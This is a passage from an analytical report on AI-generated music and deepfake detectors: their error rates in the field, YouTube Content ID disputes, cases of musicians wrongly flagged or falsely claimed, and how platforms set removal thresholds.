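| Published Deezer method | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 93.6 |
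| M5 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| RawNet2 | 31.6 | 3.8 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Q-SVM | 27.4 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 31.9 |
| Ircam Amplify | 9.0 | 28.9 | not tested | 42.1 |
| Resemble AI | 70.8 | 35.3 | not tested | 29.8 |

The first five detectors in the table, all neural networks that work from a picture of the sound's spectrum, exceeded 99% balanced accuracy on familiar data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI tracks caught and the share of human tracks cleared. ResNet18+Spec made no mistakes on the human test tracks but flagged 71.6% of the Free Music Archive recordings as AI. AST, which also scored perfectly on familiar data, was right about 79.8% of the older recordings, and most of the others were right less than 60% of the time.

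A likely explanation is that the networks learned to tell apart the collections they trained on. All the human music in training came from two sources, and a network can learn to recognize how a source records or compresses its files as easily as it can learn to recognize a generator's output. The published Deezer method is less prone to this because it looks only for spectral peaks in fixed places, and it correctly classified 94.4% of the unfamiliar human tracks.

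The Deezer method did well on old human music but often missed tracks from generators it had not been trained on. When Liu and colleagues left one generator at a time out of the training data, it missed 97.3% of the tracks from Lyria RealTime, 96.6% of those from the open-source model Riffusion and 61.3% of those from Udio, though only 1.7% of those from Suno. ResNet18+Spec missed less than 1% of the tracks from each omitted generator. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Deezer method's good results on old human music may partly reflect a tendency to label tracks as human. A service that judged detectors only by how many new AI tracks they caught would choose ResNet18+Spec and then mislabel a great deal of human music.

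The Deezer method missed the most AI tracks when their pitch or tempo was altered. The researchers shifted each AI track up or down by one or two semitones and made it 10% faster or slower, and the method then missed 93.6% of them. This agrees with the theory of the peaks, which move when the speed changes. Compressing AI tracks to MP3 at ordinary quality raised the miss rate to 12.3%, while adjusting their loudness raised it to only 5.2%.

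The two commercial services did badly. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of AI tracks overall, including 93.2% of Riffusion's but none of Suno's, so it would do better than its average suggests on a service where most AI tracks come from Suno. It also flagged 9% of human tracks as AI, a serious error rate for any service that pays artists. Resemble AI, which mainly detects fake speech, flagged 70.8% of human tracks and missed 85.2% of Suno's, so on this evidence it is unsuitable for judging songs.

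These results don't show that Deezer's own figures are wrong, because the version tested may differ from the one Deezer uses. Liu and colleagues trained the published method on their own data and gave it ten-second clips, although it works by averaging over a whole track. With 30-second clips, its false positive rate on familiar music fell from 2.0% to 0.66%. Deezer has also applied for patents on two detection methods and says it has made progress on recognising generators it has no training data for.

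Training data also makes a large difference. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, a study from Deezer's research arm, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) trained the same method on music from the Free Music Archive. Their version flagged none of the archive's held-out human tracks, while the version Liu and colleagues trained on other music flagged 5.6% of the archive's older tracks. A detector's false positive rate therefore depends on the music it is checking, and Deezer's rate may not apply to a service with different uploads.

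MUSEBENCH's standard test contains only about 1,990 human tracks, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, fifteen times the rate Deezer gives. Its newest Suno songs come from version 3.5, released in the summer of 2024, so it can't measure how well detectors handle the songs people upload now.

### Edited, broadcast and mixed music

Most tests compare finished human recordings with untouched AI output, but many uploads are neither. People post remixes and slowed-down versions, play music under speech, and combine AI parts with their own playing.

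In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) collected AI versions and human edits of the same songs from YouTube. They adapted a large pretrained audio model to tell the two apart and tested it on songs it had not been trained on. Its balanced accuracy on whole videos was 81%. On ten-second clips, it correctly identified 84% of the AI clips but mistook 28% of the edited ones for AI. Ordinary audio processing leaves marks in the spectrum that can resemble those left by a generator.

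The test's exact rates deserve little weight because it covered only about a hundred videos and the team had to judge from titles, descriptions and listening whether an upload was a human edit. The directions of the errors matter more, because speeding up an AI song can hide it from a detector, and editing a human song can make it look artificial.

Detection is harder still on television. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 hours of real broadcasts, half with AI music and half with human music. It measures performance by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of AI music caught and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. A detector trained on clean music scored 0.992 on clean tracks and 0.186 on television. A version trained on music mixed with speech scored 0.472 on television.

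Most of the errors were misses. Human music generally received scores near zero, so false alarms were probably few. If so, an F1 score of 0.186 means that the detector caught only about one AI clip in ten. The AI tracks were not unusually hard to detect, since the dataset included only tracks that five detectors, including this one, had identified as AI from clean audio. Speech, sound effects and the archive's low-quality audio caused the misses. The archive stores sound at 8,000 samples per second, far below what a music service receives, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an average one. It is still relevant to video platforms, where music often plays under someone talking.

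Better accuracy would not solve the problem of songs that mix human and AI parts. Rigaud and colleagues took 150 songs with separate vocals and accompaniment and passed one of the two through Encodec, which leaves the same kind of trace as a music generator. They then remixed the parts and ran the reproduced Deezer method on the remixed songs.

At normal loudness, the detector labelled 98.7% of songs with real vocals over an artificial accompaniment as fully AI-generated. It flagged 55.3% of songs with artificial vocals over a real accompaniment. That share fell to 12% when the vocals were 12 decibels quieter and rose to 88.7% when they were 12 decibels louder. The detector relies mostly on high frequencies, where drums and cymbals usually drown out a voice.

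The detector is better at flagging AI backing tracks than cloned voices, which is the opposite of what policing imitation requires. It misses nearly half of songs that put a cloned voice over a human band, a common form of voice clone. When a real singer uses an AI backing track, it almost always classifies the whole recording as AI-generated, even though the singer is imitating nobody.

Rigaud and colleagues also built a detector that judges vocals and accompaniment separately, taking into account how loud each is at every moment. Separating the parts with ordinary software and testing each one had failed because traces of the accompaniment leaked into the extracted vocals, so 94.7% of real voices over artificial accompaniment were labelled fake. The new method cut that to 26.2%. That error rate is still too high for any decision about money, and the team says a system like this should allow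 for recourse where it could cost artists income.

### Faces and voices in the field

Face deepfake detectors show a similar gap between laboratory and platform performance, and the gap is wider for video than for still images. Researchers usually report results as AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

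Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, gathered more than 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. One leading face detector was 99% accurate on a standard laboratory dataset and 69% accurate on these clips. Some of the errors came from features that honest uploaders often add. One detector's accuracy fell from 84.9% on plain footage to 58.9% when the researchers added subtitles and to 44.6% when they added scrolling comments. Heavy skin smoothing, a common effect of beauty filters, raised the share of genuine faces that another detector took for fakes from 27.1% to 39.3%. Brightening the face raised the share of fakes that the same detector missed from 21.7% to 35.0%.

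Many face detectors look for the seams left by pasting one face over another, and a fully generated video has none. In *SynthForensics* (2026), 12 face detectors lost an average of 27 points of AUC when tested on wholly synthetic videos of people instead of manipulated footage. Heavy compression then lowered the average AUC of a slightly larger group of detectors from 68% to 45%, worse than guessing.

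AUC overstates how useful a detector is to a platform that has to keep false alarms low. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven video detectors, each set to flag 5% of real footage. On average they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of generated crisis videos, depending on the generator, while flagging 5% of videos at random would have caught 5%.

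Commercial tools do better, although less well than their makers usually advertise. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested them in September 2025 on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. The best image tool, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time. None of the three video tools exceeded 77.3%, and because 81.5% of the videos were fake, calling every video fake would have been more accurate. The tool from Hive, a content-moderation company, was the best of the three at ranking videos by how likely they were to be fake, with an AUC of 78%, but at its standard setting it labelled two thirds of the fakes as real. That setting suited these videos poorly, and an ordinary customer could not have known this.

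In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), the vendor BitMind reports weaker results for its own detector than vendors usually publish. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the detector caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos in a collection that had circulated online in 2024. At its default setting, it caught 58% of the fake videos but also flagged 14% of the real ones. On an older academic benchmark of AI images, it caught 99.9% with the false positive rate again held at 1%.

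Detection looks strongest on speech. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a voice-detection company reports three errors in 4,524 files and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The company has an interest in the result, but the test's organiser scored it and keeps the answers secret. According to the same paper, open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on audio that circulated in 2024, so the gap between the best commercial systems and free ones seems to be large. The benchmark does not show how well these systems would work on singing or on a voice under music.

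Even good voice detectors can mistake genuine speech for fake if it carries an AI watermark. Several companies hide watermarks in the speech their generators produce, and a detector trained on this speech may come to treat the watermark itself as a sign of fakery. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added such a watermark to genuine English speech and sent it to a commercial detector. The detector's false positive rate rose from about 4% to 13%. The researchers tested 100 clips per watermark, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but people who clean up their own voice with an AI tool that leaves a watermark face a real risk of being flagged.

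Even when human experts compare voices, a separate test is needed to tell whether a person spoke. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), practising forensic voice examiners compared recordings and rated how strongly the evidence favoured a single speaker. They gave some modern clones ratings that overlapped those of genuine recordings, because their procedure measures whose voice it is and includes no calibrated test of whether a person spoke. Matching a face and detecting a fake one are also different tasks, so the error rates in the face-deepfake studies are not estimates of how often YouTube's face matching fails.

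### From error rates to wrong decisions

The number of human tracks a detector wrongly flags depends on upload volume as well as its error rate. Deezer receives about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. If it also received 90,000 human tracks a day, a false positive rate of 0.01%, the upper limit Deezer gives, would flag 9 of them a day, or about 3,300 a year. The 5.6% rate that the published method showed on unfamiliar human music would flag 5,040 a day, or about 1.8 million a year.

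Precision hides much of this difference. If the detector catches 99.8% of the AI tracks, it correctly flags 89,820 a day. Its precision is then 99.99% with 9 false flags a day and 94.7% with 5,040. A manager could be satisfied with 94.7% even though thousands of musicians a day would be falsely labeled.

Imitations are far rarer than AI-made tracks, and there the arithmetic goes the other way. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the share of imitations the detector catches (its recall) and *f* its false positive rate. Then

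precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If a million uploads include 1,000 imitations, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 990 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 other uploads, which is 9,990. About 9% of the 10,980 flagged uploads are imitations, so a platform that deleted everything flagged would remove about ten legitimate uploads for each imitation.

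Lowering the false positive rate would help much more than improving recall, since only 10 imitations remain to be found. Cutting the rate to 0.1%, as in the speech benchmark, would bring precision to about 50%, and cutting it to 0.01% would bring it to about 91%. At the vendor's figures for fake videos, 24% recall and a 1% false positive rate, only about 2% of flagged items would be imitations. The base rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, because no platform has published a count of imitations among its uploads. A lower base rate would reduce all these precision figures.

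A second check can improve precision. After the first scan, imitations make up 9% of the flagged items, compared with 0.1% of all uploads. If another detector with the same error rates examines only those 10,980 items, it keeps about 980 imitations and about 100 false positives, which raises precision to about 91%. This works only if the two detectors make mistakes on different items. Two detectors trained on similar music may both misclassify the same unusual recording. A voice match followed by an artifact detector is a better pair because they test for different things. A person can then check the remaining flagged items.

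### When to remove and when to demote

Suppose a platform has a flagged item and knows the probability *p* that it breaks the rules. Call the cost of removing a legitimate item C_FP, the cost of a false positive, and the cost of leaving up a violation C_FN, the cost of a false negative. If the platform removes the item, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

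(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 90%. For the flagged items in the million-upload example, where *p* is about 9%, immediate removal makes sense only if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a wrong removal. That might be true for a fake celebrity endorsement that sends viewers to a sham investment scheme, but it is unlikely for a fan's cover song.

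Demotion, which means leaving an item online but keeping it out of recommendations, changes both sides of the comparison. A wrong demotion usually costs the uploader less than a wrong deletion, because followers can still find the track and the platform can easily reverse the decision. Demotion also prevents less harm, since the imitation remains available. If a wrong demotion costs *d* and a rightful one prevents a share *s* of the harm, the platform should prefer it to doing nothing when

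*p* > *d* / (*d* + *s* × C_FN)

In an invented example, leaving up an imitation does 10 units of harm, deleting a legitimate track does 90, wrongly demoting one does 5, and demotion prevents 80% of an imitation's harm. Deleting a track is then better than doing nothing only if the probability that it is an imitation is above 90%. For demotion, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 8), or about 38%.

| Probability of a violation | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of demotion | Expected cost of deletion |
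|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 4.1 | 63.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 45.0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

At 95%, deletion is better than doing nothing, but demotion is better than either. Once a platform can demote, the only added benefit of deletion is preventing the last 20% of the harm, and with these numbers that justifies deletion only above about 98%. Having a milder penalty therefore lets a platform act at a lower threshold, and should also make it less ready to delete.

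Deezer roughly follows this approach. It keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations, and since July 2026 it has planned to delete only those that fraudsters use to collect royalties and those that nobody has played for at least six months. Fraudulent plays are evidence of wrongdoing besides the detector's result, and wrongly deleting a track without listeners costs its maker little income. Demotion has less of an advantage over deletion for a new artist with no followers, who may depend on recommendations for nearly every listener. For that artist, *d* is close to C_FP, so the lower threshold is no longer safe.

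The formula must use the probability of the specific violation being policed. A detector may give a 99.9% probability that AI made a track, but if only one AI track in a hundred imitates somebody without permission, the chance that the track is an unauthorized imitation is about 1%. Deleting it as an imitation because of its AI score would usually be a mistake. Demoting it for being AI-made is a separate policy with different consequences.

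A detector's score may not match the probability that an item is fake. Miyachi and Uys found that, among images and videos from circulation, items their system scored at about 65% on average were fake about 87% of the time. On heavily altered images, the system was badly overconfident. A platform that applied a 90% threshold directly to such scores would not get the balance of mistakes it had chosen. Lin and colleagues add that platforms rarely learn whether the items they judge are actually fake, and that a threshold that works this year may fail as generators and compression change.

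A platform can reduce this problem by having people investigate a random sample of uploads at each score level, including some that the detector cleared. The share of violations at each level estimates the probability that an upload with that score is a violation, and the cleared uploads help show how many imitations the detector misses. Reviewers would need to repeat this when the mix of uploads changes, and they would often have to ask the artist to determine whether an upload is an imitation.

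## What happens to legitimate creators caught by mistake?

A musician who has copied nobody can still lose income, a video or a whole release when software wrongly flags their work or another uploader wrongly claims it. Most of the evidence comes from YouTube's Content ID, which has run since 2007 and for which YouTube publishes claim and dispute figures. Content ID looks for copied music, whether or not AI made it. Its record is still relevant to AI imitation because the likeness claims YouTube introduced in August 2026 follow the same sequence of match, claim and dispute, and are too new to have a record of their own.

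### What the dispute figures measure

YouTube's Content ID generated 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, a summary of YouTube's transparency report by the copyright news site TorrentFreak. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube and came from only 4,454 rights holders. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes.

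Software issues almost all Content ID copyright claims on YouTube. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that rights holders made only 0.31% of that year's claims by hand. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims and 0.54% of the automated ones. The higher rate for manual claims may mean that people make more mistakes than the software, or that they handle the doubtful cases it leaves to them.

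YouTube reads such figures as a sign that the system works. Its report on the second half of 2023 described disputes as rare and said that when one arises, its process offers uploaders "real recourse". The report also argued that the claimant and the uploader are almost always better placed than YouTube to work out who holds the rights.

Neither the dispute rate nor the success rate measures how often claims are wrong. The dispute rate leaves out every wrong claim that nobody contests. Many uploaders know they have used somebody else's song, so the low rate probably does mean that a lot of claims are right. But an uploader may also ignore a wrong claim because the video earns almost nothing or the claimant's name looks official. The success rate covers only people who objected, and they probably had better cases than those who did not.

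YouTube also counts a dispute as a success for the uploader if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days. In a 2023 experiment with 29 disputed claims, claimants approved eight of the disputes and let the other 21 expire. A company with thousands of claims worth a few cents each may let a valid one lapse because answering costs more than the claim is worth. A rejected dispute doesn't prove that the claim was valid, because the claimant decides the dispute.

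Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims. Even if all of those claims were wrong, the published figures give little indication of the total number of wrong claims, which depends on what share of them uploaders overturned.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders overturned | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
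| 10% | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 2% | 433 million | 17% |

All these numbers would be lower if some of the successful disputes involved valid claims that nobody defended. YouTube's figures are consistent with every row of the table.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, made a similar objection to YouTube's first report, which covered the first half of 2021. It argued that creators are afraid to dispute claims because a dispute can lead to a formal removal request, a removal can bring a copyright strike, and a creator with enough strikes can lose the channel. EFF described one music reviewer who accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from his videos, to avoid months of fighting. Other creators told EFF that YouTube took longer than the promised 30 days and gave them no one to call.

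According to YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023, uploaders filed about 4.3 million disputes and direct appeals, and only 13,486 of these, or about one in 300, ended in the removal of a video. A first dispute is therefore safer than many creators seem to think. Appealing after losing a dispute is riskier. Uploaders won 54% of the 179,008 appeals, but 7.5% ended in a removal, and in another 38% the uploader cancelled the appeal or the video was gone before a removal took effect. Those uploaders may have backed down because they feared a strike or because the claimant was right.

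In that period, 94% of uploaders who lost a first dispute did not appeal. Some probably gave up too early, since uploaders won 75% of appeals in 2025. EFF relied on what individual creators told it, so its account is good evidence that the fear exists, but not of how common it is.

### An outside audit of Content ID

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to dispute by uploading music whose legal status they already know. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) did this in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They prepared 15,740 videos with music over a blank screen and kept them all private. They recorded who made each claim, which right it asserted and in which countries it applied.

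One sample contained 30-second Spotify excerpts of 4,000 commercial recordings, from well-known to obscure. All were under copyright, so a perfect system would have claimed every one. Another contained 790 recordings of classical works whose copyright had expired, many of them from concerts at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The performers or the museum had released these recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. YouTube's rules bar anyone from claiming such recordings through Content ID, so any claim in this sample was a mistake.

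Content ID claimed 54.7% of the commercial recordings and 45.4% of the free classical ones. It identified the right work in 97.9% of its claims on commercial recordings. On the classical sample, it identified the right composition in 92.6% of claims but matched the performance to the wrong recording every time. For example, it might mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for another artist's 2010 recording.

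Content ID makes these mistakes partly because it compares melodies as well as recordings, so that publishers can claim cover versions. Recordings by two pianists playing the same Bach prelude from the same score will be similar under either test. Content ID also relies on claimants to state what they own, and YouTube does not require them to say when the copyright expires.

The second weakness invites abuse. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on the free classical recordings, more than twice as many as any other claimant. Its claims and those of its apparent affiliates relied on wrong information about composers. One Haydn piece, for example, was credited to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over works that the claimant doesn't control.

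Other mistakes look like carelessness. The team tested early twentieth-century works that were still under copyright in Europe, some of which were free to use in the United States. Of the 641 claims they recorded on those free works, 315 applied in the United States anyway. Claimants seem to choose the countries where their claims apply for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each piece.

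YouTube looks for bad reference files, and when it removes one, it releases every claim that depends on that file. Until then, a single file can cause many wrongful claims. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up claiming other channels' videos containing the same footage, including NASA's own.

The 45.4% false positive rate is for a kind of music especially prone to this error. It is not the share of all claims that are wrong, which also depends on how many people upload such recordings. The team did not test new songs by independent musicians, or parody and other uses that the law may allow without permission. They uploaded the classical recordings in late 2023, and YouTube may have improved its checks since. They could see only the labels on claims, not the reference files behind them, so some apparent matching errors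 may have been labelling errors. Even so, the study shows that Content ID can be wrong about nearly half of one category of music while uploaders dispute well under 1% of its claims overall.

Content ID also gives small rights holders less protection. Among recordings of average popularity, it claimed about 90% of those from the three major labels and 58% of those from independent labels, and the gap was widest for obscure music. The researchers could not tell how many independents had been shut out and how many had chosen not to take part. A musician whose recordings are missing from the database can't collect on copies of them, and somebody else may register them first.

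### The Murphy Campbell case

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, ran into an AI imitator and a false copyright claimant within about three months. In January 2026 she found songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the vocals sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had used her YouTube performances to make AI covers and released them under her name. O'Brien (2026), in *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated.

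Murphy Campbell needed time and persistence to get the covers taken down. "I became a pest," she said. By April they seemed to be gone from Apple Music and YouTube Music, but at least one was still on Spotify, where it had been moved from her profile to a separate one, also called Murphy Campbell.

The claims on Campbell's YouTube videos came later. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) recounts that on 25 March, the day *Rolling Stone* published an article about the fakes, someone using the name Murphy Rider uploaded a series of videos through Vydia, a distributor with access to Content ID. The videos never became public, but the uploader used them to claim ownership of the music in several of Campbell's videos. YouTube told her she was "now sharing revenues with the copyright owners" of the music in her video of "Darling Corey". The songs are old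 enough that nobody owns them, but Campbell has rights in her own recordings of them.

Vydia released the claims and banned the user. Its founder, Roy LaManna, said the claims were separate from the AI covers and did not involve AI. He argued that a fingerprint match needs the same recording and that "an AI interpolation won't create a claim". He thought someone had noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the databases distributors use to recognise music, and had registered them first.

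His explanation is plausible, and copying her audio would have been the easiest way to get a match, but he overstates how exact a match has to be. In the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues, every claim on the free classical recordings pointed to a different performance, and Content ID can match a melody as well as a recording. A reference file containing an AI cover of Campbell's song could have matched her original. Nobody outside the companies seems to have heard the reference files, so it remains unclear whether they contained her recordings or AI covers. OECD's *AI-Generated Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the AI songs led to the fraud, but the published reporting doesn't establish that.

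LaManna also said that only 0.02% of the more than 6 million claims Vydia had filed, or about 1,200, were invalid, a rate he called "amazing" by industry standards. Uploaders got 0.35% of all Content ID claims released through disputes in 2025, a rate about 17 times as high. Vydia may be more careful than other claimants, or it may count a claim as invalid only after finding that the claimant had no rights. Like YouTube's figures, Vydia's can include only the bad claims that came to light, and Campbell's came to light after she had already been in the press.

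An artifact detector could have helped with the covers but not with the false claims, which somebody made against the artist using a tool meant to protect artists. Spotify's trial of profile approval would have let her decline the covers before they reached her page. She told O'Brien that she was sceptical, because big companies' promises to musicians tend to disappoint, but that she would try it.

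### Human musicians labelled as AI

AI-music detectors can harm musicians whom nobody has accused of imitation. The dancehall veteran Papa Michigan recorded his album *So Many Roads* with live musicians. In 2026 the distributor TuneCore told him that one track, "Who Can Be Against Me", showed signs of generative AI tools trained on "datasets that are not properly licensed", and declined to distribute the release. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) reports that he appealed, called the track a wholly human studio recording and asked for a person to review it. He then took the song off the album and released the rest on 14 August.

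One flagged track was enough for TuneCore to hold up the whole album. This approach makes a mistaken hold more likely as an album gets longer, whereas Deezer's album-level labels are meant to reduce errors. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human tracks and its mistakes are independent, a ten-song album has a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, mistakes probably cluster on the same album, which lowers that chance but means an artist may have several songs flagged at once.

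The American metalcore band Zao had a similar experience in April 2026 with its EP *Pillars*, according to *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. TuneCore, which had distributed Zao's music for more than ten years, questioned whether the band had used generative AI. The band published its recording sessions to prove it had not, and at first couldn't reach a person who could explain the decision. That month TuneCore's parent company, Believe, had announced that it would use detection to block music made with unlicensed generators, even if AI had contributed only part of a track.

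Some kinds of music seem more likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Evon Mullings, who runs the Jamaica Music Society, told the Jamaica Gleaner that drums locked exactly to the beat and vocals with heavy Auto-Tune, a pitch-correction effect, can cause a detector to flag a song as machine-made. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that electronic music, including synthesizer tracks from the 1980s, is falsely flagged most often, and that darkwave and post-punk songs are also affected. This fits the laboratory finding that detectors can mistake ordinary audio processing for a generator's traces. But neither source gives error rates by genre, and supporting Boisvert's claim that detectors often do more harm than good would require measuring both the harm they cause and the harm they prevent.

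In *The AI Purge Has Begun*, a newsletter post prompted by events at DistroKid, Gouveia (2026) also says that crackdowns on AI songs are deleting real artists. Distributors have reason to be strict, because letting AI tracks through risks trouble with labels and streaming services, while rejecting a human musician by mistake risks losing one customer. Universal Music Group sued DistroKid in September 2026, accusing it of distributing infringing recordings and low-quality AI content, which DistroKid denies.

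A false label also harms musicians more than it used to. Until recently it usually meant less promotion, but Bandcamp has now banned AI-generated music, Tidal is about to, and YouTube is cutting its payments for such music. Because of the same detection error, a musician can now lose their place on a service or part of their income from it.

Listeners make false accusations too, which platforms have no way to correct and musicians cannot appeal as they can a distributor's decision. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years in the business, remade a song he had first released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers what they thought of it. About 10% mentioned AI, according to 凤凰网, and some doubted that he had made the song himself. Producers now look for undeclared AI use by other musicians, and a Reddit forum collects the names of suspects.

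### Bot plays that the artist did not buy

Services also look for fake plays, and an honest artist can end up with some. Bot operators have a reason to mix real artists' songs in with the tracks they want to be paid for, because it makes the bots look like ordinary listeners. A musician may also pay for what looks like ordinary promotion and get bot plays. In either case, a service can't tell from the plays alone who ordered them.

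How much a wrongly flagged artist loses depends on the penalty. Suppose that Ana, the singer with a million genuine plays worth $10,000, also receives 100,000 bot plays without her knowledge. If the service doesn't count the bot plays, she still gets her $10,000. If it removes her music for the month, she loses all of it. Excluding the bot plays works almost as well against a real fraudster, who earns nothing either way, so it makes sense to remove music only when the service has separate evidence that the artist was involved.

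It is unclear how often services penalize legitimate creators by mistake. *AI Bots Stole My Music* (Lyman-Schmidt, 2026) describes a Philadelphia musician's encounter with fake artists and bot listeners, but personal accounts like this can't show how many artists have lost music or royalties over plays that someone else bought.

### Appeals, and who bears the loss meanwhile

Content ID has the best-documented appeal process. YouTube sets a time limit for the claimant at each step, and the uploader wins if the claimant misses it.

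| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant releases the claim, reinstates it or, rarely, files a removal request | 30 days |
| Appeal | The claimant releases the claim or files a legal removal request | 7 days |
| Counter-notification, after a removal | YouTube checks the form; the claimant must then show that it has gone to court | 10 business days |

If each claimant uses all the time allowed, the three steps take about seven weeks, not counting the uploader's own delays or YouTube's checks. An uploader whose video has been blocked can often skip the first step. TorrentFreak reports that 10,698 claims reached a counter-notification in 2025, and that fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

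YouTube holds a video's advertising revenue during the dispute and appeal and pays it to whoever wins, so a creator who contests a wrong claim mostly faces a delay in payment. This applies to most cases, because claimants chose to run advertisements in 96.4% of the claims on the free classical recordings and to block the video in only 2.6%. But a blocked video earns no revenue to hold, and views lost in its first weeks may never come back.

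The arrangement protects only creators who dispute. Suppose a dishonest claimant makes 1,000 baseless claims on videos that each earn $5 a month. Even if 20% of the uploaders dispute and win, the claimant keeps $4,000 a month from the other 800. When it loses a dispute, it gives up only money it was never owed. The real deterrent is that YouTube can withdraw access to Content ID and distributors can ban users, as Vydia did. But that works only after somebody notices a pattern, which individual uploaders can't easily see.

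To help small creators without giving more power to dishonest claimants, Arnórsson and colleagues suggest that YouTube could let many more people search for copies of their work, while keeping stricter checks for anyone who wants to claim a video's revenue or block it. Campbell could then have found copies of her recordings herself, and a stranger would have needed more than a private upload to claim her income. The checks would cost money and could slow honest claims.

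Creators who face a legal removal request have a harder time. YouTube restores a video if it accepts the uploader's counter-notification and the claimant doesn't go to court. In the second half of 2023 it forwarded 21.4% of counter-notifications to the claimant and rejected 75.8%, either because they lacked details the law requires or because they didn't explain the uploader's right to the material. YouTube says it is not a court and cannot decide who owns a work, so an uploader who has the right to use the material can still fail to get a video restored by filling in the form badly.

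In October 2026, the writer and musician Samantha Shokin temporarily lost a YouTube video of her own recording after a copyright complaint from Media Nov Records, a company that runs 500 YouTube channels. She had recorded 50 seconds of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic, and the video had reached about 125,000 views. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), which relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that two counter-notifications failed and that the company did not answer her messages.

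When 404 Media contacted the company, it asked Shokin for original audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later it withdrew its request, saying that the video had "not generated revenue or received views". The video came back about a day later, but the company said it was giving up no rights and intended to go to court. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) also reports the withdrawal. Shokin's experience shows that a false claimant can outlast a creator who follows the procedure, but it doesn't show how often the ordinary route fails, because journalists tend to hear about the cases in which it has.

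Musicians whom a distributor rejects as AI have fewer safeguards, since the distributor both makes the accusation and rules on it. Mullings told the Jamaica Gleaner that musicians can send the distributor's support team proof of creation, such as video of the session, screenshots of the project in the recording software, or the raw audio parts (stems). Stems alone are weak proof, because software can now split a finished song into parts. A project file with months of edits or film of the players is better evidence, but a hobbyist may have kept only the final mix.

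A rejected release earns nothing during the appeal, so there is no revenue to hold for the musician. Someone with a release date, a tour or a paid advertising campaign can lose more from a month's delay than the track would have earned in royalties. Papa Michigan got his album out by leaving off the disputed song, and for many musicians that will be cheaper than waiting to win an appeal.

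## Who pays for finding and removing imitations?

Besides the musicians caught by mistake, four groups bear the cost of policing imitations: platforms, record labels, distributors and the artists being imitated. None of these groups publishes its full spending, so any estimate of the total has to rely on list prices, takedown counts and assumptions about wages.

### What platforms spend

A platform can build its own detector, as Deezer did, or rent one, and rental prices vary widely. The voice-analysis company Modulate lists a price of $0.07 per hour of audio on its product page, *AI Music Detection*. AI or Not's *Get AI Detection API Key for Free* lists music detection at $0.005 per second, or $18 per hour, which is more than 250 times as much. A business plan in AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing* takes 25% off audio checks, which leaves most of the gap in place.

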